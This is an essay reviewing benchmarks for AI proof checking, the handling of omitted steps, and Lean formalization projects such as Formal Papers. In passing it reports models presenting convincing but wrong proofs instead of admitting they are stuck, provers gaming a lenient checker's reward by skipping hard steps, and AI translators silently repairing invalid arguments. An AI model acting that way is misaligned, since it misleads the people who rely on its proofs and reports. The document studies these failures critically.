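The best prover, GPT-5.5, rejected almost half of the valid proofs. The best checker, GLM-5.2, was a fairly weak prover. Across all 11 configurations, the ranking by proving correlated only 0.21 with the ranking by balanced F1, but 0.78 with the ranking by true negative rate. Better provers therefore tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs, though some also rejected many valid ones. With only 91 proofs, small differences between models don't mean much.

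*Hard2Verify* gives a more optimistic comparison. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked their own answers, and on most problems the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that writes 60% of its steps correctly can judge 60% of them correctly by accepting every step.

The prover scores also depend on a checker. Kong and colleagues used an automatic checker that they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if the proof passes every time. On 94 proofs outside its training data, the checker had a balanced F1 of 82.1 for verdicts, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5, but it still accepted 15% of the invalid proofs.

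The trained checker accepted 23% of the invalid proofs without the rule about eight readings and 15% with it. If its mistakes had been independent from one reading to the next, it would have caught practically all of the invalid proofs in eight readings. This suggests that the checker usually makes the same mistake each time it reads a proof.

Other researchers use general-purpose models as graders. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science, has GPT-5.5 judge each proof three times and accepts it if at least two verdicts are favourable. One author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors about 6% of the time.

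An approved proof is most likely to be wrong when few of the submitted proofs are valid. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 rejected 41, so the seven it approved were all wrong. Giving it a reference solution, or taking a majority vote over five judgments, did not fix this.

### Newer models

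Companies have since replaced many of these models. VerifierBench has the most recent results of the four benchmarks in the first table, and the newest models tested on it include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the four papers that introduced the benchmarks reports scores for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, for example. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tests both, partly on judging individual claims in proofs that two computer programs are equivalent. That skill is related, but results on such proofs can't replace results on ordinary mathematical prose.

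Newer models may well do better than any in these tables. On all of VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort scored 64.9 with reasons, and the older GPT-5.2 scored 57.7. But on the 31 shared problems, their scores were almost the same, at 58.0 and 58.6.

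## Why these benchmarks miss the checking of incomplete proofs

A newer model may score higher on these benchmarks without being any better at checking proofs with missing steps. There are five separate reasons to suspect this, some much stronger than others.

### The authors had to leave nothing out

Ordinary proofs skip routine algebra and simple deductions to stay readable, as *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes. But in the main benchmarks, language models wrote the test proofs as answers to set problems, and researchers usually told them to leave out as little as possible. For *Hard2Verify*, three models were instructed to write "correct, detailed, and complete proofs" for 80 problems. The researchers kept 200 of the 240 answers, and those they dropped included answers with a few long, dense steps, a style many specialists use.

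The most explicit rules come from Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They compare the style of models' proofs on 382 competition problems with known final answers, after discarding solutions that are wrong or incomplete. They told the models that wrote the proofs: "Do not skip computation steps in your proof." Another model then judges whether each proof is complete, using a prompt with these rules:

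| What the author does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Skips a step that needs little reasoning | Still complete |
| Skips a short computation | Still complete |
| Misses an edge case that is easy to settle | Still complete |
| Calls a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious | Incomplete |
| Skips a long algebraic computation, even after outlining the method | Incomplete |
| Extends a pattern without proving it | Incomplete |
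| Cites a theorem that is hard to find online | Incomplete |

The prompt therefore lets a proof omit some steps, but not long computations. If an author calls a step trivial, the judge has to assume that the author doesn't know how to derive it.

Suppose an author writes "expanding both sides proves the identity", and the expansion has 60 terms. A specialist can confirm this in seconds with a computer algebra program and would probably not want to see the terms. Under these rules the proof is incomplete. Petrov and colleagues repeat the rule about algebra in their prompt for judging correctness, so under that prompt the same proof is also incorrect.

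The completeness prompt also tells the judge not to verify whether the proof is correct, so a judge who follows it never has to find out whether a missing step holds. With the functions fₙ, an author could pass for a = 2 by writing out a detailed but faulty derivation of the uniform bound, while an author who leaves out the two-line derivation for a = 1 might fail. Skipping verification is reasonable for a study of style, since a separate check compares the final answers.

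Kong and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to the models that wrote proofs for ProverBench. The VerifierBench proofs went through the same curation process, so they were probably written under similar instructions.

The best reply is that models leave gaps too. Most of the invalid VerifierBench proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained an unjustified leap or an incomplete argument, as did 145 of the 251 that Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker checker, accepted. Gonzalez and colleagues describe analysis proofs in QEDBench that look sound but confuse pointwise with uniform convergence, a fault close to the one in the sentence about fₙ. People also wrote some of the available material. Xie and colleagues built ProofGap from textbook solutions, which often leave conditions unstated, such as that a quantity is nonzero or a series converges.

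The test proofs contain plenty of gaps, but probably the wrong mix of fatal and harmless ones. A model that has to write everything out will mostly leave a gap because it overlooked a step or couldn't prove it, whereas a specialist often skips a step on purpose after working through it. If 60% of the omissions in models' proofs were fatal, but only 5% of those in specialists' papers, a checker that treated every omission as fatal would be right 60% of the time on the benchmark and 5% of the time on the papers.

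Researchers can't fix this just by asking models to be brief. When Petrov and colleagues tried it on 11 models, the median share of solutions that passed both checks fell by 5.5 points with a mild request and by 10.9 with a stronger one. They attribute the drops to models omitting essential steps or asserting them without proof. Part of the larger drop may come from a mismatch in the rules, since the stronger request no longer included the ban on skipping computations, but the published prompt for judges says the models were given it.

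### The checker may already know a proof

Most of the test problems come from competitions, exams and textbooks, so they have known solutions. A checker can recall the standard proof, or find one itself, and compare the text with it. In the faulty proof about √2, for example, the false rule is easy to spot for anyone who remembers the usual version. A good score earned this way doesn't show that the checker could judge an argument it could not have found.

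Graders seem to do better when they have a known proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares graders with and without material such as a reference solution. Without such material, a grader scored weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points out of 7) an average of 1.7 points too high. In 16 of the 20 cases with the largest disagreements, the proof was polished but fundamentally wrong.

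The reference solution helps the checker even more in the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, who inserted their errors into that solution. In one of their two settings, the checker receives the original and can find some of the errors by comparing the two texts. The other setting withholds the original, so it tests this skill better.

Benchmark designers have tried to rule out recall. In *Hard2Verify*, 78.5% of the answers are to open-ended problems, where a checker can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. But the official solutions are public, and newer models may have seen them in training. Gonzalez and colleagues reworded the QEDBench problems and searched online for solutions. They found solutions to 88 of the 214 problems for which the search gave a clear result. Models scored only 0.017 higher on those 88 problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, so published solutions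 apparently gave them little help in writing proofs. A checker could still work out its own proof of an unpublished exercise.

A stronger reply is that GLM-5.2, a fairly weak prover, was the best checker on the 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both proving and checking. It almost certainly judged many proofs correctly for problems it usually failed to solve.

The most useful number would be each checker's score on just the problems it can't solve, but Kong and colleagues report only totals. GPT-5.5 scored 62 as a prover on these 31 problems, so it failed about 12 of them, which have roughly 35 proofs to check. That would be enough for a rough estimate, but not a precise one.

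*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems, 23 of which their contributors describe as open research questions. But the models write the proofs and mathematicians grade them, so the results don't measure how well AI systems check such proofs.

### The theorem is nearly always true

Exam writers normally ask for proofs of true statements. A checker that can't fill a gap may therefore conclude that the missing claim is probably true because the theorem is. Someone reading a new paper can't rely on the theorem being true. If every invalid item in a benchmark is a bad proof of a true theorem, no item tests whether a checker would notice a gap that hides the fact that the theorem is false.

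Even when a theorem is true, the claims missing from its proof may be false. For a = 3/2, the author's conclusion about fₙ is true, but the uniform bound is false. A benchmark of true theorems can contain many gaps like this.

Some test proofs also reach false conclusions. In 27 of its 94 failures on ProverBench, GPT-5.5 misjudged whether the statement was true or which direction it had to prove. Kong and colleagues describe a model that tried to refute a true statement. A checker can spot that easily, since the problem asks for a proof. Proofs for problems with a final answer can also reach the wrong answer.

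The published error categories don't show how often a missing claim is false. As an example of an unjustified leap, Kong and colleagues describe a proof that assumes an invariant subspace is the direct sum of its intersections with the eigenspaces. An invariant subspace is one that a linear map sends into itself, and an eigenspace is a set of vectors that the map multiplies by one fixed number.

If the eigenspaces together span the whole space, the claim is a standard fact, and a research paper could use it without proof. But the claim is false for the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y). Its only eigenspace is the x-axis, and the whole plane is invariant but intersects that eigenspace only in the x-axis. The label "unjustified leap" would fit both cases.

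*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) mentions a training dataset that includes false statements, each with a model-written proof. Any proof of a false statement is invalid, so no expert has to label these proofs. But the dataset has no human assessments, so it doesn't show whether a proof fails at a written step or at an omission.

### Labels are least certain where a gap decides the verdict

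As an example of how disagreement about omissions affects a benchmark, suppose two experts grade 100 proofs. In 80 of them, the verdict depends on something the author wrote, and the experts agree. In the other 20, it depends on something the author left out. The experts agree on 14 of these and split on 6, which a third expert decides.

| | All 100 proofs | The 20 with a decisive omission |
|---|---|---|
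| Agreement between the first two experts | 94% | 70% |
| Checker that gets every omission wrong | 80% | 0% |
| Checker that tosses a coin for each omission | 90% on average | 50% on average |
| Checker that matches the experts wherever they agree | 97% on average | 85% on average |

All three checkers are right on the other 80 proofs, so even the one that fails on every omission scores 80%, which would look respectable. The checker that tosses a coin on omissions scores only 7 points below the best checker overall, but 35 points below it on omissions.

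The last row is also about the highest score a checker can expect. If the split cases are matters of taste, a checker can't use mathematics to predict what the third expert will decide, so it matches 3 of the 6 on average. A score of 19 or 20 out of 20 would then reflect luck or familiarity with that expert's taste. If the researchers drop the 6 disputed proofs, the labels improve, but the benchmark loses the gaps that are hardest to judge.

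Real figures for agreement are hard to interpret for the same reason. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their 5,062 proofs, and the judges agreed 90.4% of the time. The researchers estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the judges make mistakes independently. But the agreement rate would also be 90.4% if the judges always agreed on four fifths of the proofs and agreed on 52% of the rest, which is hardly better than chance.

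Dekoninck and colleagues also have evidence that taste doesn't cause most disagreements between judges. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge had overlooked an error. More careful reading might have prevented those, but clearer instructions would not have. However, the conditions favored agreement, because the proofs were for contest problems, the guidelines specified which omissions were acceptable, and judges could abstain if they found a solution too complex or convoluted. An overlooked error may also be a gap that one judge filled without noticing.

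Graders seem to agree less often on research-level work. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade some of the same answers, the graders gave the same score on a 0-to-3 scale in 56.2% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning contained a logical mistake, agreement ranged from 66.7% to 93.7%. These numbers come from a small sample and aren't directly comparable with the 90.4%, because the scales differ.

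### Equal scores can hide opposite faults

A checker can go wrong on gaps by accepting fatal ones or by rejecting acceptable ones. Here are two invented checkers on 100 proofs, half with an acceptable gap and half with a fatal one:

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable gaps accepted (of 50) | 50 | 30 |
| Fatal gaps rejected (of 50) | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
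| Balanced F1 | 75% | 75% |

Even balanced F1 gives them the same score, because it treats the two rates symmetrically. But suppose 1,000 proofs arrive, 100 with acceptable gaps and 900 with fatal ones. The lenient checker approves 460, of which 360 have fatal gaps. The strict checker approves only 60, all acceptable, and rejects the other 40 acceptable proofs. A journal that wants to know which submissions it can trust would choose the strict checker. An author looking for mistakes in a draft that is probably correct might prefer the lenient one, since it raises no false alarms about acceptable gaps.

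This criticism applies most clearly to studies that report one figure, such as the 90.8% accuracy that Dekoninck and colleagues give for GPT-5 as a judge. QEDBench, Hard2Verify and VerifierBench report both kinds of mistake, but their rates cover all the proofs together, so a checker that is good at spotting false statements can still score well if it is bad at judging gaps.

VerifierBench also counts even recoverable errors against a proof, although under its annotation guide such errors do not necessarily invalidate one. Passing a proof whose only fault is a small omission therefore lowers a checker's true negative rate as much as passing a proof with a fatal gap. A checker that followed the standards of a research journal would probably look too lenient.

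Graders are also sometimes too strict. When a solution omits one trivial step or mislabels one point, the automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* sometimes treats everything that depends on that step or point as unproven. It then gives a low mark to a solution that human graders would consider mostly right.

### The case for demanding complete proofs

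One could accept all these criticisms and still think they hardly matter, because an AI author can write out every step. People leave out steps partly to save effort, but a model can easily add them and also supply a short version for human readers. The added steps can make checking far easier because they split long gaps into short ones.

Steps that a model leaves out of a proof also deserve less trust than steps that a specialist leaves out. Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost never report being stuck and instead present convincing but incorrect proofs. So when a model labels a step trivial, it makes sense to assume that it can't prove that step.

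Strict marking is especially useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward when a checker accepts its proof. If the checker accepts "clearly" in place of the hardest step, the model can earn the reward without proving that step, and training reinforces skipping hard steps. If the checker wrongly rejects a proof with an acceptable gap, the model can still earn the reward by writing the proof in more detail.

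However, a checker can become too strict. After Kong and colleagues trained their checker on additional expert-labelled proofs, most of them invalid, it accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. Adding repaired proofs as positive examples raised that share to 81.4%.

Full write-ups have other drawbacks. They can be tiring to read, and Petrov and colleagues estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions are already 3.5 times as long as they need to be. More steps also give a checker more chances to raise a mistaken objection. Somebody still has to decide what counts as complete, since even the strict prompt allows proofs to omit short computations.

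A model asked to fill a fatal gap may produce a persuasive false argument. That is still an improvement, because the error is now in a written step that a checker can examine. Requiring full detail is therefore sensible for new proofs by AI systems, and benchmarks of detailed proofs are a reasonable test of the checkers that would enforce this requirement. But nobody can impose it on the existing literature, where the author may be unavailable or dead, so a checker has to judge the gaps in those papers as they stand.

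### Which criticisms hold up

| Criticism | How well it holds up | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The test proofs have the wrong kinds of gaps | Well, since the instructions to authors are public | The share of omissions that are fatal, in models' proofs and in specialists' papers |
| The checker may already know a proof | As a limit on what scores show, though the size of the effect is unknown | Scores on problems that the checker can't solve |
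| No gap hides a false claim | Only for false theorems, because false intermediate claims do occur | Scores on plausible false theorems whose proofs fail at an omission |
| Labels are least certain where gaps decide | Plausible, but with some evidence against it | Agreement between experts on those proofs alone |
| One score mixes opposite faults | Completely for single figures, partly for pairs of rates | Both rates for proofs whose verdict depends on an omission |

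None of the benchmark papers reports the numbers in the last column. Researchers could get some of them without collecting new proofs, because the data for QEDBench, Hard2Verify and VerifierBench are public. Experts could mark the proofs whose verdict depends on an omission, record whether each missing claim is true, and recalculate the scores for those proofs alone.

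## Whether formal proof makes the question unnecessary

Better benchmarks for checking prose would be wasted effort if people soon stop checking prose. Brando Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that mathematics is heading that way. The post criticizes QEDBench, which Miranda considers carefully made but aimed at the wrong target. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody needs to judge a prose proof that has a formal version.
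2. The hard part of getting a formal version is translating the theorem faithfully. Once that is done, an AI agent can find the formal proof.
3. Lean checks that proof without relying on anyone's opinion, whereas several AI judges can agree with each other and all be wrong.
4. A judge then has only one job left, which is to decide whether the formal statement means what the author meant.

If this is right, QEDBench measures a skill that Lean will soon replace, rather than the one people will still need. Miranda prefers VeriBench, which tests whether agents can write a formal theorem that covers everything it should. Agents have mostly failed at this so far.

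*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) explains why formal proof would save so much work. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages, but the theorem's statement is short, and a reader who trusts Lean only has to check the statement.

A formal proof has no gaps, so whoever translates an informal proof into a formal one has to fill in the missing steps. This moves the difficulty from the checker to the translator. Miranda's argument depends on AI systems being able to fill in those steps.

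### What AI systems formalized in 2026

The best evidence for Miranda's view is how quickly AI systems have improved at autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a language like Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, introducing the post on the Xena blog, writes that he would not have believed this in 2024.

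AI systems have also formalized some of the largest proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean and took eleven days and six billion output tokens, according to Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*. In November, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Others can import its definitions and theorems into their own proofs.

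Smaller projects are getting cheap. Jana and colleagues built AIProver, an agent that is given a theorem and its prose proof and must write both in Lean. They tested it on theorems with no public Lean version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on 41.9% of them within four attempts, and on 79.8% with AIProver's help, at about $1.55 an attempt. Recent research is harder. Jana and colleagues note that no model has proved more than 20% of the 41 theorems in ArXivLean, which come from new papers.

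Even people who work on formal proof have doubts about the pace of formalization. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally, but that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

### Formal Papers

In early December 2026, Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a collection of existing mathematics and computer science papers that AI had translated into Lean. Its home page describes it as experimental. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the Lean statements match the papers.

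Reports differ on its size. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites an outside survey that found 27,939 papers on December 5. A Czech news item by miho, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, gives 25,031, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026.

The records list a key result as refuted in 1,109 papers, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). That is about 4% of the collection. About 75% of the papers have smaller remarks, for instance about differences in wording. These are not counts of confirmed errors. According to the metadata, AI agents reviewed the records and nobody has contacted the authors yet.

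A flag can be wrong because a formal counterexample refutes only the Lean statement, which may differ from the one in the paper. A translator who forgot that Lean's natural numbers include zero would report Fermat's Last Theorem as refuted. The AI may also have missed a convention that specialists take for granted, such as rings having an identity, or used an old version of the paper.

Some flags still look serious. One concerns a 2025 paper on ergodic theorems, which are about long-run averages. The paper implies that certain averages tend to 1, but in the AI's example their real part stays at one half. The published version contains the same claim. The AI suggested a repair but also listed other problems it could not fix. Another flag concerns a 2026 conference paper on computational complexity, which adds a rule to a proof system to make the system more powerful. According to the AI, the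 new rule already follows from the old ones.

An author has confirmed at least one of the smaller findings. In a 2018 paper by Noam Zeilberger, the AI found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy way to fix it. Zeilberger (2026) writes that the fault and the fix are obvious in hindsight, and suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma, which is true. The referees apparently accepted a bad reason for a correct claim, which is the mistake that a benchmark of true theorems can't rule out.

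This is a success for formalization, but Lean can certify only a repaired proof of the lemma, not the claim that the original step was faulty. That claim is an informal judgment because it depends on comparing the Lean code with the paper. An AI system made it, and Zeilberger confirmed it by rereading the passage.

Some of the formal proofs are also conditional. If a paper relies on a big known theorem that nobody has formalized yet, the project may add that theorem, which it calls a megatheorem, as an axiom. The metadata lists these axioms so that readers can check them. If the AI has misstated one, every proof that uses it is in doubt.

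### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard's November post on Xena explains what to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applies the questions to the Lean files behind its own website, puts them roughly like this:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
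4. Does a second kernel agree?

A Lean expert can usually answer the first question easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of code. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib, which doesn't have the necessary definitions yet. In Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

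Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a proof wouldn't rule out extra entries in the list, because they would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

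Compiling can be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs such code in a sandbox, since in theory it could delete his files.

Axioms need checking because anyone can add one to a Lean file, and Lean will accept whatever follows from it. This is fairly easy to check because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but the list needs some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland found that eight of its theorems depended on an extra standard axiom under a newer release of Lean, although neither their proofs nor their meaning had changed.

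A second kernel protects against bugs in the first. Lean's developers had to deal with soundness bugs, which could let a false proof through, in August 2026, although Miranda writes that the kernel can't be confidently wrong. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response, a single command that rechecks a proof with several kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved under close human supervision that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, so a bug in Lean's own compiler is unlikely to affect both. Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds, so there is little reason to skip this test.

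Artificial Wasteland's results suggest that errors are now more often in the statements than in the proofs. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release, and thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files prove. The sample is small and comes from one website, but it fits Miranda's view that a judge should concentrate on statements. Results from ShadowBench, a benchmark that Jana and colleagues cite, also fit this view. Its best agent wrote Lean versions of research-level statements that compiled in 61.8% of cases, but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

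### When formalization fails

Miranda's argument is weaker in claiming that the proof is the easy part once the statement is right. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models 200 formal statements in mathematical analysis to prove in Lean. Half are undergraduate textbook exercises and half come from doctoral exams.

Experts wrote the Lean statements, and three others translated each one back into ordinary mathematics to check whether its meaning had changed. A statement passed if at least two of the three approved it. The experts also had to add conditions that the original problems left out. One exam question asks for a proof that every closed convex set in a certain kind of space contains a point closest to any given point. The empty set is closed and convex but contains no points, so the Lean version requires the set to be nonempty.

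Pu and colleagues also asked three of the models for ordinary prose proofs of the same problems. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved, with one attempt in prose and 32 in Lean:

| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, prose | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

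GPT-5.5 had the best results in Lean, but it solved only 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral ones in eight attempts.

The prose scores are probably a bit too high, because GPT-5.5 graded those proofs and it accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs on VerifierBench. But even if a quarter of GLM-5.1's accepted proofs were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have solved more than 120 of the 200 problems in prose, compared with one in Lean.

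Many of the failures had little to do with the mathematics. Models cited mathlib theorems that don't exist, or confused ordinary real numbers with Lean's type for numbers that may be infinite. They also left proofs unfinished, sometimes by writing "sorry", a placeholder the author uses to mark a gap so that Lean accepts the claim for now.

Formalization may not stay as hard as it was in MA-ProofBench, where the models had to write each proof in one go. An agent like AIProver can read Lean's error messages and try again. But the results do show that a failed formalization can reveal little about the prose proof. The proof may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the system may just be bad at Lean.

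How much we learn from a failure depends on how often the system succeeds with valid proofs. Suppose that 1,000 prose proofs arrive, half of them valid, and that the system never manages to formalize an invalid one:

| Share of valid proofs it formalizes | Failures | Valid proofs among the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 995 | 495 (50%) |
| 80% | 600 | 100 (17%) |
| 98% | 510 | 10 (2%) |

A proof that the weakest translator fails to formalize is about as likely to be valid as one that nobody has tried to formalize, while a failure by the strongest is a good reason to suspect the proof. Better translators therefore make Miranda's approach more useful for rejecting proofs as well as accepting them. But they will probably fail most often on proofs that have long gaps or come from fields with few formal definitions, so their average success rate could be misleading for those proofs.

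Lean also can't determine directly that a prose proof is invalid. It can check a formal proof that the claim is false, but somebody has to find that proof first. If the claim is true and only the argument for it is bad, no such proof exists.

### When Lean accepts a different proof

A successful formalization may not follow the submitted argument. For example, the faulty proof that √2 is irrational uses the false rule that a number dividing a² always divides a. Mathlib already contains the theorem that √2 is irrational, so a translator could cite it in one line. Lean would accept this without checking any step of the faulty proof.

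The functions fₙ give a less obvious example. For a = 3/2, the author's uniform bound is false, but the integrals do tend to 0. A translator who can't prove the bound may notice the exact formula for the integral and use that instead. Lean then certifies the conclusion, while the false claim stays in the paper. If the author uses the bound again later, in an argument that needs it, the paper still has a serious error.

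According to Jana and colleagues, a good formalization must be accepted by Lean, have a complete proof, state the original theorem, and follow the original argument. Lean checks the first two requirements, but the other two need a judge. Jana and colleagues think current checks for whether a proof follows the original argument are too unreliable to use in training. They also cite FaithformBench, which found that AI translators often silently correct invalid steps.

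Silent corrections would change the calculation about the 1,000 proofs. Suppose the system formalizes 80% of the valid proofs and also repairs and formalizes 40% of the invalid ones. Then 200 of its 600 successes come from invalid proofs. All 600 are still good evidence that the theorems are true, but a third of them would be wrong if taken to mean that the submitted proof was valid.

Miranda could reply that people mostly care about the theorem, and sometimes they do. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin formalized it. Slides from Lean (2026) say that the team verified and simplified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. Scholze wanted to know whether the theorem was true, so a formal proof that took a different route would have served him just as well.

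Other readers need the argument itself. A student's grade depends on what the student wrote, and a mathematician who wants to adapt a method needs to know whether the method works. A Lean certificate alone also doesn't explain why a theorem holds. DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that solving problems mechanically, without human understanding, produces only "dead logical artifacts". That seems too strong, since Scholze had real doubts and formalization settled them.

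Requiring a separate Lean lemma for each of the author's claims would keep a formalization closer to the paper. The false rule about a² would then need its own lemma, and no proof of it would compile without `sorry` or an added axiom. Someone would still have to compare the lemmas with the paper, but that is easier than comparing two complete proofs.

### Checking a typed sketch

Some systems keep the outline of a proof separate from its details. In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), a language model writes a typed sketch, which is an outline in a small formal language. Each step gives a goal, the facts it uses and a method, such as splitting into cases, induction or contradiction. Parts that the model hasn't proved yet appear as holes, each with an exact statement of what has to be proved.

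A small trusted program, again called a kernel, turns each step into obligations, which are the claims that have to hold for the step to work. Suppose the goal is that for every whole number n, either n or n + 1 is even, and the sketch says only "split on whether n is even". The kernel produces two obligations:

- If n is even, then n or n + 1 is even.
- If n is not even, then n or n + 1 is even.

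The first is immediate. The second follows from setting n = 2k + 1, which gives n + 1 = 2(k + 1). The kernel can prove an obligation with its own rules or pass it to an outside solver. The solver has to return a certificate that another small program can check, so the proof doesn't rely on the solver being correct.

If an obligation fails, the kernel reports the step and the kind of problem, such as a missing lemma or a condition that doesn't hold. The language model then revises only that step, and the kernel rechecks whatever the change affects. The kernel accepts the theorem only when no holes are left.

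The fixed rules help with gaps because they determine what each step leaves open, so no judge has to decide whether an omission is important enough to examine. A failed obligation also shows where the problem is, which a failed formalization of a whole paper may not do.

Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher proved 92.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, and 44.6% of the undergraduate problems in ProofNet, compared with 88.9% and 37.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. These tests measure how well the system finds proofs of formal statements, not how well it would check someone else's prose proof.

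To use it that way, one would have to translate the submitted proof into a sketch and stop the model from changing the argument during repairs. Otherwise, the model could silently replace a bad step with a good one, as in full formalization. A sketch is also hard to check if it leaves even one long gap. Kommuru and colleagues note that a very abstract sketch leaves large, difficult obligations, while a very detailed one is almost a full formal proof. The obligations are precise, but the kernel or a solver still has to prove them.

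### Where informal checking is still needed

For some purposes, Miranda is largely right. If people have checked the definitions in a new theorem's Lean statement, a formal proof that passes the Xena tests is much better evidence that the theorem is true than a favourable verdict from any AI judge. An AI system that can supply such a proof should do so, and its users then don't need to know how well models grade informal proofs. This will apply to more of mathematics as projects like the Stacks formalization add definitions.

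Informal checking remains necessary when the written argument itself matters, as in refereeing, grading and reusing a method. It is also necessary in fields where nobody has formalized the definitions. Even Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization is limited to problems whose statements need few definitions beyond those in mathlib. Informal checking is also needed to find out why an attempt to formalize a paper failed.

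Formalization even creates new work of this kind. If about three quarters of the papers in Formal Papers have remarks, then roughly 20,000 papers need someone to compare a remark with the text. The reader has to decide whether the AI found a real error, missed a convention or mistranslated a sentence. This requires knowing what the author meant and which steps the author left out on purpose, which Lean can't determine.

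## Tests that remove steps or make the checker supply them

Ordinary test proofs have gaps wherever the author happened to leave them, mixed with other faults. Researchers can learn more about how a checker handles gaps by creating the gaps themselves or by making the checker fill each gap before accepting the proof.

### Deleting steps in stages

In a staged deletion test, researchers get the checker's verdict on a complete proof. They then delete some steps, ask for a new verdict in a fresh conversation, and repeat until almost nothing is left. They score the checker by comparing where its verdict changes with where the experts' verdicts change.

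Here are five versions of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, with invented votes from ten experts:

| Version | What remains of the proof | Experts who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose p₁, …, pₖ are all the primes, and let N = p₁⋯pₖ + 1. Since N > 1, some prime p divides N. But p is on the list, so it also divides N − 1. Hence p divides 1, which is impossible. | 10 |
| 2 | Suppose p₁, …, pₖ are all the primes, and let N = p₁⋯pₖ + 1. Some prime divides both N and N − 1, which is impossible. | 10 |
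| 3 | Suppose p₁, …, pₖ are all the primes. None of them divides p₁⋯pₖ + 1. | 9 |
| 4 | Consider p₁⋯pₖ + 1. | 6 |
| 5 | Clear. | 0 |

A strict checker that accepts only versions 1 and 2 agrees with 35 of the 50 votes, and so does a checker that accepts everything, even "Clear". Comparing turning points distinguishes them, because the strict checker stops accepting proofs after version 2 and the other never stops. Most experts stop after version 4.

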